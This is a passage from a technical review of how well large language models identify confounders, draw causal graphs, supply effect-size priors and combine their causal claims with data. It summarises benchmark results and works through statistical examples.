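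The training data for both GPT-4o and Claude evidently included material about the trial, because both models' answers mentioned the confounding in its placebo group even though the prompts did not. Results might well be worse for a less famous study, and stronger models might do better. Huntington-Klein and Murray promised to release their code so that others could repeat the test, but nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

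### Fifteen graphs for a statin study

An analyst can also ask a model for a whole causal graph and read the confounders from it. Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, tried this for a hypothetical study of whether statins prevent cardiovascular disease. They ran four styles of prompt on GPT-4o and one on o1, three times each, which produced 15 graphs. They checked the graphs for seven factors from a standard risk score: age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. Doctors use such scores to decide who should take a statin, so these factors can affect both the treatment and the outcome.

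All 15 graphs left out race, though seven contained the other six factors. Leaving out race would cause no bias if race affected statin use and heart disease only through variables the analyst had already adjusted for. Aziz and Brookhart think bias is likely, given the well-documented racial disparities in heart disease. Six graphs, including all three from o1, also left out cholesterol. That omission is at least as serious for this study, because high cholesterol is the main reason doctors prescribe statins.

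One graph had arrows in both directions between statins and cholesterol. High cholesterol leads a doctor to prescribe a statin, and the statin then lowers cholesterol. Cholesterol is a confounder before treatment and a mediator after it, so a correct graph needs a separate node for each. No model can determine whether "cholesterol" is a confounder unless the question includes when it was measured.

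Some of the papers the models cited to support their choices did not exist. In the worst run, GPT-4o invented four of its ten citations. Another run with the same prompt cited ten real and relevant papers, though two had a wrong name, year or title. A model's references are therefore not evidence that its claim has a source until someone has looked them up.

### Tests of newer models

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) is the most informative test of a 2026 model. It tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions from political science papers and textbooks, each with its dataset and a description of the variables. The model had to choose a study design and a set of control variables, then estimate the effect. Its controls counted as correct if they included the smallest sufficient adjustment set and nothing from a list of harmful variables, such as mediators and colliders.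 Harmless extra controls were allowed.

GPT-5.3 included the necessary controls in 76% of questions, avoided the harmful ones in 94%, and did both in 71%. Unlike the 2024 models, it left out necessary controls more often than it added harmful ones. These rates are averages, and performance varied widely between study designs. The counts in the last column are calculated from the error rates Sawarni and colleagues give for each design.

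| Design | What the analyst compares | Questions | Controls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression discontinuity | People just above and just below a cutoff | 44 | 43 |
| Difference-in-differences | Changes over time in treated and untreated groups | 67 | 48 |
| Instrumental variable | People with and without an outside push towards treatment | 22 | 11 |
| Adjustment for measured variables | Treated and untreated people who are otherwise alike | 40 | 20 |

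The model did best with regression discontinuity, where the analysis relies mainly on the cutoff and often needs no controls. On the 40 questions where the analysis depended entirely on the adjustment set, it was right half the time. However, 24 of them concerned one group of datasets, about home visits to infants, which GPT-5.3 wrongly treated as a randomised trial. Sawarni and colleagues suggest that the word "assignment" in the question misled it. Memorisation may also have contributed, because the data come from a real randomised experiment that a statistician later altered to create confounding. The score might be quite different on other subjects.

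Wrong controls didn't always make the estimate inaccurate. Across the 40 questions, the median error was only 4%. The benchmark also counts only one design per question as correct, although researchers could sometimes defend another, and it includes no score for human analysts.

Slightly older models gave similar results. In *CauSciBench*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to o3 and GPT-5 mini, on published studies. The models identified the outcome about 94% of the time and the treatment about 81% of the time, but chose the right controls only 49% to 55% of the time. A question usually names the treatment and the outcome, but a model has to use knowledge of the subject to choose the controls.

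In *General-Purpose Versus Domain-Specific AI for Systematic Confounder Identification in Multiple Sclerosis*, Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk compared the confounders chosen by language models with an official list. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, had reduced 160 candidate variables to 28 confounders for studies of multiple sclerosis drugs. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89% of the 28, but just 43% of the variables it proposed were on the list. Gemini 3 found 43% of the 28. Together, the models invented or garbled 22% of their citations. Claude's extra variables included insurance status and time since the last relapse, which IQWiG had excluded. Both normally precede treatment, so adjusting for them would probably do little damage.

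A specialised retrieval system in the same comparison had the same recall as Claude and a precision of 100%. The system drew its answers from regulatory databases, and if these included the IQWiG paper, it could have looked up the list. All three researchers work for a company, Pharos Labs.

### Pairs with no causal relation

A model that finds a causal link between any two health variables will also label too many variables as confounders. In *CausalNHANES*, Gao, Lin and Hu (2026) tested nine models for this tendency, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model received 80 scenarios based on a large US health survey, 20 of which had no causal relation. Every model claimed a causal relation in at least one of those 20.

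Each of the nine models that Gao and colleagues tested failed at least one of 20 scenarios, but this doesn't support their conclusion that current models lack genuine causal reasoning. A model that answered 90% of such scenarios correctly would still have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of failing at least one of 20. If all nine models were that accurate and their errors were independent, all nine would fail at least one about a third of the time. The number of failures per model would be far more informative. The benchmark also includes a task on identifying confounders, but it is scored only as a pass or fail and left out of the overall mark.

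High scores on formal tests are no better evidence. CLadder, a popular benchmark, consists of questions about adjustment sets, collider bias and similar topics, generated from artificial causal graphs. Recent models often score over 90% on it. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) removed the graph description and background conditions from CLadder questions. Nobody can derive the answers by formal causal reasoning without this information, yet the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

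Clarke and colleagues traced this to patterns in the questions. Many questions about an average effect can be answered by checking which of two probabilities is larger, because adjusting for the confounders almost never reverses the answer. A random forest, a simple prediction program that doesn't represent cause and effect, reached 87% overall and 100% on collider bias after training on superficial features of the text. The language models may have learned the same shortcuts, since many copies of the benchmark are online. They may also be able to reason about adjustment, but their CLadder scores can't establish that.

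### Confounders that nobody measured

No adjustment set can include a variable nobody recorded. Analysts therefore ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain their result, which is a form of *sensitivity analysis*. The idea goes back to the debate over smoking in the 1950s, when nobody could name a hidden factor that would fully explain smokers' higher risk of lung cancer. If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, such a factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers.

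The *E-value* turns this argument into a number. Suppose an unmeasured confounder is associated with the treatment by a risk ratio of a, and with the outcome by a risk ratio of b. The largest risk ratio that it could produce by itself between treatment and outcome is ab / (a + b − 1). The E-value is the strength needed if both associations are equal. Setting a = b = E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, where RR is the observed risk ratio, and solving for E gives

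E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In one study, people who had ever smoked had 2.132 times the risk of pulmonary fibrosis, scarring of the lungs, after adjustment for age, sex and two measures of where they lived. The E-value is 2.132 + √(2.132 × 1.132) = 3.69. A hidden confounder could explain the result if it were associated with both smoking and fibrosis by a factor of 3.69 each. If one association were only 2.5, the other would have to be 8.7. The analyst first inverts any risk ratio below 1, so 0.80 becomes 1.25 and has an E-value of 1.81.

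Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, asked four models to calculate E-values for eleven results from four published studies, without giving them the formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated all eleven correctly, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. A calculator could do this arithmetic, but judging whether a confounder as strong as the E-value indicates is likely to exist is harder and takes knowledge of the subject.

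The models had to rate whether unmeasured confounding could explain each association as "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely". In one respect, ChatGPT and Claude were more careful than the published smoking study, which dismissed unmeasured confounding for all its associations together. Both models dismissed it only for the strongest ones. But Claude's eleven verdicts follow the E-values exactly. It answered "highly likely" for E-values below 1.4, "possibly" for those between 1.7 and 2.1, and "unlikely" for those above 3.6. A program with two E-value cutoffs would have given the same verdicts without any medical knowledge.

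Xiang and colleagues also asked each model for three possible unmeasured confounders per study and judged the suggestions plausible. Some were useful. For a study of Alzheimer's drugs and survival, three of the models named disease severity, which can affect both the choice of drug and how long a patient lives. ChatGPT named diet, sleep and stress instead. Other suggestions were risk factors for the outcome but not clear confounders. All four models proposed genetic predisposition for the smoking study, but a gene that predisposes people to lung scarring confounds the result only if it is also linked to smoking. Claude and Gemini proposed respiratory infections, which could be a consequence of smoking and therefore a mediator. The prompt always required three suggestions, so a model that produced only one good candidate still had to add two others.

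### When the model and the expert disagree

Huntington-Klein and Murray acknowledge that a model's answer might be right even when it differs from the experts'. Their 60 supposed non-confounders include cigarettes per day, insulin use, swollen ankles and breathlessness at night. Yet the expert lists include smoking, diabetes and heart failure, and heart failure can cause both the swelling and the breathlessness. A model that labels cigarettes per day a confounder is hardly wrong. The expert lists also changed between 1980 and 2024, so an answer could match one list and contradict another.

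The models' inconsistency is a better reason to distrust them than their disagreement with experts, since reordering the options reversed some of GPT-4o's answers.

Data could settle some of these disputes. In the placebo group, the true effect of taking the pills is almost certainly close to zero, which is why Debertin and colleagues also used the trial to compare ways of drawing causal graphs. An analyst could adjust for the model's list, then for the experts' list, and see which brings the difference in deaths closer to zero. *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?* (2026), an overview of a study of the same trial, describes a similar test of discovery algorithms used by novices. The resulting adjustment sets left more bias than the experts' sets in the more complex analyses, which followed the patients over time. Huntington-Klein and Murray compared only the labels,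 so the amount of bias a language model's list would have left is unknown.

A single trial of this kind is not enough, because errors in a list can cancel out by luck and produce an estimate near zero. Analysts can repeat the test with *negative-control outcomes*, which the treatment is known not to affect. The large-scale adjustment study used 160 of them across 12 treatment comparisons. However, a model that wrongly adjusts for mediators in other studies could pass all such tests, because when the treatment has no effect, there is none for a mediator to carry. Catching that mistake requires a treatment with a known, nonzero effect, such as the job training in LaLonde's experiment.

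A model can't necessarily identify the confounders by examining the data. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models invented data about a drink, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial every time, even when it was harmful. These models are old, but thirteen models also had trouble with data in the newer *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), where they had to find the direct causes of an outcome by collecting observations and running experiments. Even when they had enough observations to estimate an effect, they failed to construct a suitable estimate in 80% of cases with linear relations and 68% of the others.

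Analysts can settle many disputes by checking when the variable was measured, without having to judge the model. If the variable was recorded before treatment, adjusting for it usually does little harm, apart from the exceptions described earlier. If it was recorded afterwards, the treatment may have affected it, and the analyst needs a specific reason to adjust for it. Someone has to make this check for every variable, which becomes impractical when a model draws many graphs. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5 mini to draw a separate causal graph for each hospital patient from their medical record. Experts could check a sample of these graphs, but reading all of them would take much of the labour that the model was meant to save.

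## Can a language model supply effect sizes and prior distributions?

A doctor prescribing a blood pressure drug needs to know whether it lowers pressure by two points or twenty, and a causal graph doesn't show that. Language models often get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, and many state their guesses with too much confidence. The strongest models of 2026 do better, at least at forecasting the results of economics experiments.

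### Combining a prior with data

Suppose a language model's prior for an effect has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new study then estimates the effect at 0.0 with a standard error of 0.1. If both are Gaussian, Bayes' rule weights each number by one over its squared uncertainty:

(0.3/0.1² + 0.0/0.1²) / (1/0.1² + 1/0.1²) = 30/200 = 0.15.

If the model had output a standard deviation of 0.02, its prior would have a weight of 2,500 against the study's 100, and the combined estimate would be 750/2,600 = 0.29. The 95% interval for that estimate would run from 0.25 to 0.33, entirely above the study's interval of about −0.2 to 0.2. The study would need 25 times as many participants to match the prior's weight.

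This formula gives an estimate between the prior mean and the study's result even when the two plainly conflict. A *robust mixture* avoids this by giving half the initial weight to the model's prior and half to a wide one, such as a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the prior that better predicted the result. In the example, an estimate of 0.0 is nearly eight times as probable under the wide prior, so the weight on the model's overconfident prior falls to 12% and the combined estimate is about 0.03. If the study had found 0.3, the weight on the model's prior would have risen to 91%.

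Statistical software should do the arithmetic of updating a prior with data. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested language models on this task, and they were inaccurate when their reasoning modes were switched off.

### Why a hundred answers may be worth one

*AutoElicit* describes a common way to obtain a prior. A language model rewrites each of two parts of the prompt ten times, which makes 100 versions of the question. For each version, the model gives a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient in a regression. The 100 distributions for each coefficient are then mixed to form its prior. If every answer has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the mixture does too, but it is wider if the answers disagree.

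Another method, logarithmic pooling, multiplies the distributions together as if each came from an independent expert. With 25 identical answers, the standard deviation would shrink from 0.1 to 0.1/√25 = 0.02, giving the overconfident prior in the example above.

The answers are far from independent. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) reports correlations of roughly 0.9 or more between the errors in different answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whether the prompt was repeated, reworded or given to the other model. By the formula given earlier for correlated forecasters, twenty answers with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.05 independent ones. In the study, the average of twenty Gemini answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer.

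A regression coefficient describes how the outcome changes with one variable while the others stay fixed. Much of the shared error seems to arise because the models' answers were closer to the change without holding the others fixed. Suppose that, with all variables standardised, floor area affects house prices with a coefficient of 0.5, bedrooms have no effect, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. Prices then rise by 0.4 per unit of bedrooms, but the correct coefficient with floor area held fixed is zero. In a causal study, the 0.4 is confounding that the analyst was trying to remove. Zou and Liu could not fix the problem by changing the prompt or converting the answers mathematically.

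### Ranges that are too narrow

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 95% intervals on 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. If the errors were Gaussian and centred on zero, the intervals would have to be 3.4 to 17 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. More reasoning effort did not consistently help.

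Riegler and colleagues found something similar for regression coefficients, though these were not causal effects. The language models gave the correct direction for the associations, but many of the narrower priors were overconfident and agreed poorly with the data.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with *conformal prediction*. They set aside 30% of the questions, divided each error by the width of the stated interval, and found the multiple that would have covered the truth 95% of the time. Stretching the remaining intervals by that multiple brought most of them close to the intended coverage. To do the same for a new drug, a scientist would need a collection of comparable effects of known size.

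Human experts can be overconfident too, so it is useful to compare models' priors with theirs, as *Had enough of experts?* (2024) did with early models. When asked about standardised effect sizes, most models centred their priors on 0.2 to 0.25, while GPT-4 centred its on about 0.5. The priors differed more between models than between tasks, and telling a model to play an expert in a particular field made no noticeable difference. For correlations, the models' priors bore little resemblance to those of real experts.

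### Does the prior beat a good default?

*AutoElicit* reports a large benefit from these priors in its urinary tract infection task, which used sensors in the homes of people with dementia. Labels were scarce because each one required a urine test. With a language model's prior, the regression reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study than with an uninformative prior. The dataset was private, so the models could not have memorised it.

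The uninformative prior was a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every coefficient. This is a weak baseline because, with little data, almost any prior that pulls the coefficients closer to zero improves predictions. *Empirical Bayes* does this without any knowledge of the subject, by centring the prior on zero and choosing its width from the data. Zou and Liu compared both defaults with Claude Opus 4.7's prior on a diabetes dataset, using 20 patients at a time. Claude's prior reduced the prediction error by 13% relative to the standard Gaussian but by less than 1% relative to empirical Bayes, so nearly all of the apparent benefit came from shrinking the coefficients.

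The clearest real gain was on 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, which were too recent for the models to have seen. With 20 sales to learn from, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's prior reduced the error by 5.8% relative to the best default. The gain fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100.

Zou and Liu then tested Gemini's priors on 18 more datasets, chosen by a rule they had fixed in advance. With 20 observations, the priors reduced the error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six datasets, made little difference on eight, and increased the error by 9% to 57% on four. Two of those four contained artificial data that did not match their descriptions, so a knowledgeable expert would have been misled as well. A robust mixture was never more than 7.5% worse than the best available method. The model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is small and cheap, and a frontier model might have done better.

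In a more favourable comparison, *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (Arai, Selby and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model's priors predicted adverse events in multi-centre trials better than priors from meta-analysis. However, those priors concern how often patients have adverse events, not the effect of a treatment.

For three of their problems, Zou and Liu generated data from known formulas, including one for how fast a particle sinks through a fluid. They described each setting to Gemini without giving the formula. Gemini gave the correct sign for every variable that mattered and exactly zero for every variable that did not, but the effect sizes were inaccurate.

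### Coefficients for a whole graph

A linear structural causal model needs a coefficient for every arrow in its causal graph. To get these coefficients, *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) splits the graph into pieces, each containing one variable and its direct causes. For each piece, it gives a language model a description of the variables, their units and their permitted ranges, and prompts it for a linear equation that computes the variable from its causes. If the equation could produce values outside the permitted range, the program repeats the prompt, up to a fixed number of times.

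The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on seven published graphs with 4 to 13 variables, running each model 25 times per graph. The raw errors are not very informative because they depend on the units. For example, on a graph of household spending, Gemini's total error was about 148,000 and Llama 3.1 8B's was about 2,500, even though Gemini estimated the relative sizes of the effects more accurately.

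The team removed the units by rescaling the coefficients for each variable so that their squares add up to one. For a single variable, the distance between the model's coefficients and the reference is then 0 if all the proportions are right and 2 if every sign is reversed. Gemini's distances, combined over all variables with at least two causes, ranged from 0.24 on a graph of food security to 2.04 on one of vocabulary.

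A variable with only one cause has a rescaled coefficient of 1 or −1, so only its sign can be wrong. Including such variables raised Gemini's distance on the food security graph from 0.24 to 2.02. Reversing a sign changes the coefficient by 2, and √(2.02² − 0.24²) is about 2, so Gemini must have reversed the sign of one effect in nearly every run. Llama 3.3 70B did the same, while the smallest model got the sign right.

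The models also performed poorly when the graph was wrong. When one false arrow was added to the household spending graph, Gemini's distance rose from 1.00 to between 1.24 and 1.99, depending on the arrow. The correct coefficient for a false arrow is zero, but the models rarely gave a value near zero. The newer Gemini model did give irrelevant variables a zero in Zou and Liu's physics problems, perhaps because no prompt had presented those variables as causes.

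### How much data is a model's knowledge worth?

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure a model's knowledge by the amount of data it could replace. They define its *equivalent sample size* as the smallest number of observations from which a standard algorithm learns to predict at least as accurately as the language model:

N* = min{N : e(N) ≤ e(LLM)}.

e(N) is the algorithm's average error after training on N observations, and e(LLM) is the language model's error. GPT-4 was given descriptions of people from a long-running US household survey and asked to predict one fact about each. The data came out after GPT-4's training ended. The table shows lower bounds at 95% confidence for two algorithms.

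| Outcome | Compared with a random forest | Compared with a penalised regression |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 590 | 676 |
| Drinking | 41 | 59 |
| Hourly wage | 17 | 20 |
| Smoking | 1 | 1 |

An analyst would need data on hundreds of people to match GPT-4 on home ownership, but there was no evidence that GPT-4 beat an algorithm trained on one person for smoking. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for averages in health, employment and finance data, and found that priors from models such as o4-mini were about as informative as five observations.

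Predicting an outcome is different from predicting an effect. GPT-4 may correctly predict that married people are more likely to own their homes, but not whether marriage causes people to buy them. Gao, Han and Liang therefore extend the definition to treatment effects. Nobody can directly observe a treatment's effect on one person, but in a trial that assigns treatment by coin flip, an analyst can multiply each treated person's outcome by 2 and each untreated person's by −2. If treated people average 5 doctor's visits and untreated people 3, the new values average 10 and −6, and their overall mean is 2, the correct average effect. The analyst can then score a model's predicted effects against these values. Gao, Han and Liang describe this method but report no results from it.

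### Forecasting the results of trials

Recent forecasts of real experiments allow a rough estimate of that missing number. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models without web access the plans of studies, nearly all of them randomised, and compared the models' forecasts with results published after each model's training ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome.

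Many of the effects were small, so a forecast of zero would often have been close too. After allowing for sampling error in the published results, Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for always guessing zero. A simple trial with N people split equally between two groups has a squared standard error of about 4/N in these units, so guessing zero is as accurate as a trial of about 100 people, and Astra's forecast is as accurate as one of about 280. This conversion is rough because a few papers with large errors dominate the averages. Vivalt also had to favour studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast.

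The models' stated uncertainty was much better calibrated than in Hobor and colleagues' test. For five of the six models, 80% intervals contained the published result 75% to 83% of the time. Those intervals include both uncertainty about the true effect and the new study's sampling error, so an analyst who wants a prior must subtract the sampling variance. If a forecast has a standard deviation of 0.14 and the study's standard error will be 0.10, the prior's standard deviation should be √(0.14² − 0.10²), or about 0.10.

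Simulating participants has worked less well than asking a model for the effect. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, gave models a profile of each person in two vaccination trials and asked how likely that person was to be vaccinated. In the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the people set aside for testing. Four open-weight models, trained on related experiments and surveys, gave estimates of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o came close at 4.2, but that was the published figure, which may have been in its training data. These models are older and mostly much smaller than Vivalt's, so the method may not be the only reason for the difference in accuracy.

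After training on a pilot sample of a fifth of the participants, the open-weight models predicted more plausible effects of 1.6 to 2.8 points. But the pilot estimate was 1.6, so the models had mostly reproduced it, including its sampling error. An analyst who used such a forecast as a prior and then added the pilot data would count the pilot twice.

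## How are a model's causal claims combined with data?

A program that combines a language model's causal claims with data needs a rule for when they disagree. Some rules always keep the model's claim as an arrow in the causal graph, while others remove the arrow if enough data contradict it. An arrow's direction is harder to correct, because when the data fit both directions equally well, most methods end up with the model's direction, however large the sample.

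### Hard constraints and soft priors

The simplest method is to treat a causal claim as a hard constraint. An analyst tells the algorithm that smoking causes lung damage, or that nothing in the study causes age, and the algorithm considers only the graphs that comply. This works well for claims that are certain, such as that a blood test in March can't have affected a diagnosis in January. But if a claim is wrong, data can't correct it, and the algorithm may get other arrows wrong to fit it.

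A soft prior enters the same claim as a probability. Suppose the model gives each possible arrow a probability p, and we treat the arrows as independent of one another. The prior probability of a graph is then proportional to the product of p for every arrow it contains and 1 − p for every arrow it leaves out. If we divide by the product of 1 − p over all possible arrows, which is the same for every graph, and take logarithms, we get a score:

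score(graph) = log P(data | graph) + Σ log(p / (1 − p)).

The algorithm looks for the graph with the highest score. The first term measures how well the graph fits the data. The second is a sum over only the arrows in the graph. An arrow that the model gives a 90% probability adds log 9, or about 2.2, one at 50% adds nothing, and one at 10% subtracts 2.2. As p approaches 1, the bonus grows without limit, so in the limiting case the arrow becomes a hard constraint that no data can outweigh.

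### How much data it takes to remove a false arrow

The first term is hard to calculate exactly, so many programs approximate it with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. In the form used here, BIC is the log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the graph, minus (k/2) log N, where k is the number of parameters and N is the sample size. The subtracted term penalizes extra parameters, which almost always improve the fit slightly, even when they describe nothing real.

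In a linear model with Gaussian noise, an extra arrow adds one coefficient. How much it improves the fit depends on r, the sample partial correlation, which is the correlation between the two variables that remains once the effect's other direct causes are held fixed. Adding the arrow changes the score by

log(p / (1 − p)) − (N/2) log(1 − r²) − ½ log N.

Suppose the arrow is false and r is exactly zero. The middle term disappears, and the arrow survives as long as log(p / (1 − p)) is greater than ½ log N, which means as long as

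N < (p / (1 − p))².

Even when there is no link, chance usually makes r slightly different from zero, which adds support for the false arrow. The last column of the table accounts for this with the usual large-sample approximation.

| Model's probability for a false arrow | Odds | Sample size at which it goes, if r = 0 | Chance that it survives in a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
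| 0.80 | 4 | 16 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 81 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9,801 | 100% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 998,001 | 100% |

Moving from 90% to 99% confidence multiplies the required sample by 121, to 9,801 patients. Few clinical studies are that large, so in most of them a soft prior of 0.99 would work much like a hard constraint. An analyst can avoid this by capping the model's probabilities, for example at 0.9. A cap seems wise because the models' stated confidence in Kumar and colleagues' test poorly distinguished right arrows from wrong ones.

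Data can add a real arrow that the model missed more easily than they can remove a false one. Evidence for a real link grows in proportion to the number of observations, N, while evidence against an absent link grows only with log N. If the model assigns a real arrow a probability of 10% and the sample partial correlation is 0.2, the arrow enters the graph at about 243 observations, compared with 117 at a probability of 50%.

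The table assumes that each arrow adds one parameter, but arrows between categorical variables often add more. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, one for each combination of the causes. A third such cause raises this to eight, so its arrow adds four parameters and the penalty is four times as large. With no association in the sample, the threshold for a prior of 0.99 then falls from 9,801 observations to about 10, although BIC is a large-sample approximation and means little with so few observations.

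### Where more data make no difference

The inflammation marker X and the fatigue score Y had a correlation of 0.5, and the graphs X → Y and Y → X fitted the data equally well. The two graphs also have the same number of parameters, so they have the same BIC.

Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.72 to inflammation causing fatigue, 0.18 to fatigue causing inflammation, and 0.10 to there being no arrow. After 100 patients with a sample correlation of 0.5, the probability of no arrow falls below one in a million, and the other two rise to 0.80 and 0.20. Their ratio is still four to one, and a million more patients would not change it. The data establish only that inflammation and fatigue are linked, and the odds on direction come from the language model. If an analyst reported an 80% posterior probability that inflammation causes fatigue, readers would naturally but wrongly assume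 that the patient data had helped determine the direction.

One wrong direction can also reverse other arrows. In the chain of viral exposure, infection and positive test, the data show that infection is not a collider, but they don't show which way either arrow points. If a model claimed that the test causes the infection, the algorithm would have to point the other arrow from infection to exposure, because the opposite direction would make infection a collider. *CauTion* criticises an earlier method because it asks a language model for the direction of one arrow at a time and works out the consequences after each answer, so a single mistake can spread through the graph.

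### Keeping the model's arrows whatever the data show

Srivastava and colleagues tested a simple combination of the PC algorithm and GPT-4. The program first builds a graph by asking GPT-4 questions in breadth-first order. It then runs PC but keeps every line in GPT-4's graph, even if the independence tests would delete it. Finally, it gives those lines the directions GPT-4 chose and orients the rest by PC's usual rules. The data can therefore add arrows that GPT-4 missed but cannot remove any that it proposed.

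The team simulated data with curved relations between variables, using the four graphs that experts had published after GPT-4's training data ended. It ran PC with two independence tests: one designed for linear relations, and a kernel test that also detects curved ones. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Reference graph | PC, linear test | PC, kernel test | GPT-4 alone | Both, linear test | Both, kernel test |
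|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Swedish buses | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| COVID-19 complications | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

On each graph, the better of the two combinations beat both PC and GPT-4. But a scientist with no reference graph would not know which combination was better. On the bus graph, the combination with the kernel test scored 0.50, below the 0.57 of plain PC with the linear test. The scores also vary between experiments. In another part of the paper, the unaltered combination scored 0.63 on COVID-19 in the lungs and 0.62 on Alzheimer's disease.

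The gains were smaller when the simulated relations were linear. The better combination still led on the Alzheimer's graph, with 0.68 against 0.56 for GPT-4 and 0.48 for PC. On the graph of COVID-19 in the lungs, it scored 0.61, barely above GPT-4's 0.60, and on the bus graph it tied with PC at 0.72.

The precision and recall figures for COVID-19 in the lungs show where the improvement came from. GPT-4 proposed 10 arrows, 9 of them right, and the reference graph has 20. Combining its proposals with the linear test gave 25 arrows, 16 of them right, so the data stage added 7 right arrows and 8 wrong ones. PC alone had found only one right arrow, so GPT-4's arrows may have helped it orient the others. GPT-4 was unusually precise on this graph. If a model proposed mostly false arrows, as models did in Kumar and colleagues' test on large graphs, all the false arrows would stay in the result.

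Srivastava and colleagues also tried removing arrows from the combined graph by p-value, and F1 fell on all three graphs they tested. Removing half of the arrows reduced F1 from 0.71 to 0.31 on COVID-19 in the lungs, from 0.66 to 0.50 on Alzheimer's disease and from 0.67 to 0.27 on the bus graph. They conclude that the combined graph is better left alone. But they describe sorting the arrows by ascending p-value and removing those at the top of the list, which would delete the best-supported arrows first, because a low p-value is evidence against independence.

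The scores are consistent with that reading. In the graph of COVID-19 in the lungs, 11 of the 13 deleted arrows were right, compared with 16 of the original 25. In the bus graph, 5 of the 6 deleted arrows were right. So the experiment gives no reason to think that deleting the *worst*-supported arrows would do harm.

Another experiment forbade certain arrows. On the bus graph, adding the experts' list of arrows that can't exist raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.70. The team had no such list for the Alzheimer's graph, so it forbade a random share of the arrows that GPT-4 had left out. F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.58 when a quarter of them were forbidden, and to 0.54 when three-quarters were. GPT-4 had missed about half of the true arrows on this graph, so its leaving out an arrow was weak evidence that the arrow didn't exist.

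### Five ways to settle a disagreement

Five methods from 2026 give the data more power over the model's claims. Three are Li and Russo's ABAPC-LLM, and CauTion and CauScientist, which come from papers of the same names. The fourth, LLM-CR, comes from *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*. In the fifth, from *DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes the first draft of the graph.

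| Method | If the data don't support the model's arrow | If the data leave the direction open |
|---|---|---|
| ABAPC-LLM | The arrow goes if a test has deleted the line | The model's direction stands |
| CauTion | A weighted vote decides | The model decides if it seems more accurate than the algorithms |
| CauScientist | The program rejects the arrow | The existing direction stays, unless experiments settle it |
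| DMCD | The program reports the conflict and the model decides | The model's direction stands |
| LLM-CR | A weighted sum of data and model scores decides | The model's score can break the tie |

ABAPC-LLM and CauTion have had the most thorough tests. Li and Russo tested ABAPC-LLM on 50 datasets drawn from each of their 54 random graphs. *CauTion* covers six published graphs with up to 76 variables and compares six language models.

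### ABAPC-LLM

This method extends a program that looks for contradictions among independence tests. In Li and Russo's example of education, race, occupation and income, education and race tested as independent both with and without occupation held fixed. Both results could be right only if education and race had no connection to the other variables, which many of the other tests contradicted. The program ranks test results by credibility and discards the least credible until at least one graph fits the rest. In the example, it discarded the false result and recovered the true graph, which the PC variant that accepted every test result could not do.

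ABAPC-LLM adds claims from a language model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt contains the names and descriptions of the variables but no data. The model answers the same prompt five times, listing required and forbidden directions, and the program keeps only the claims that appear in all five answers. A required arrow enters the graph only if the independence tests have left a line between its two variables, so the model can set the direction of an existing line but can't add a new one.

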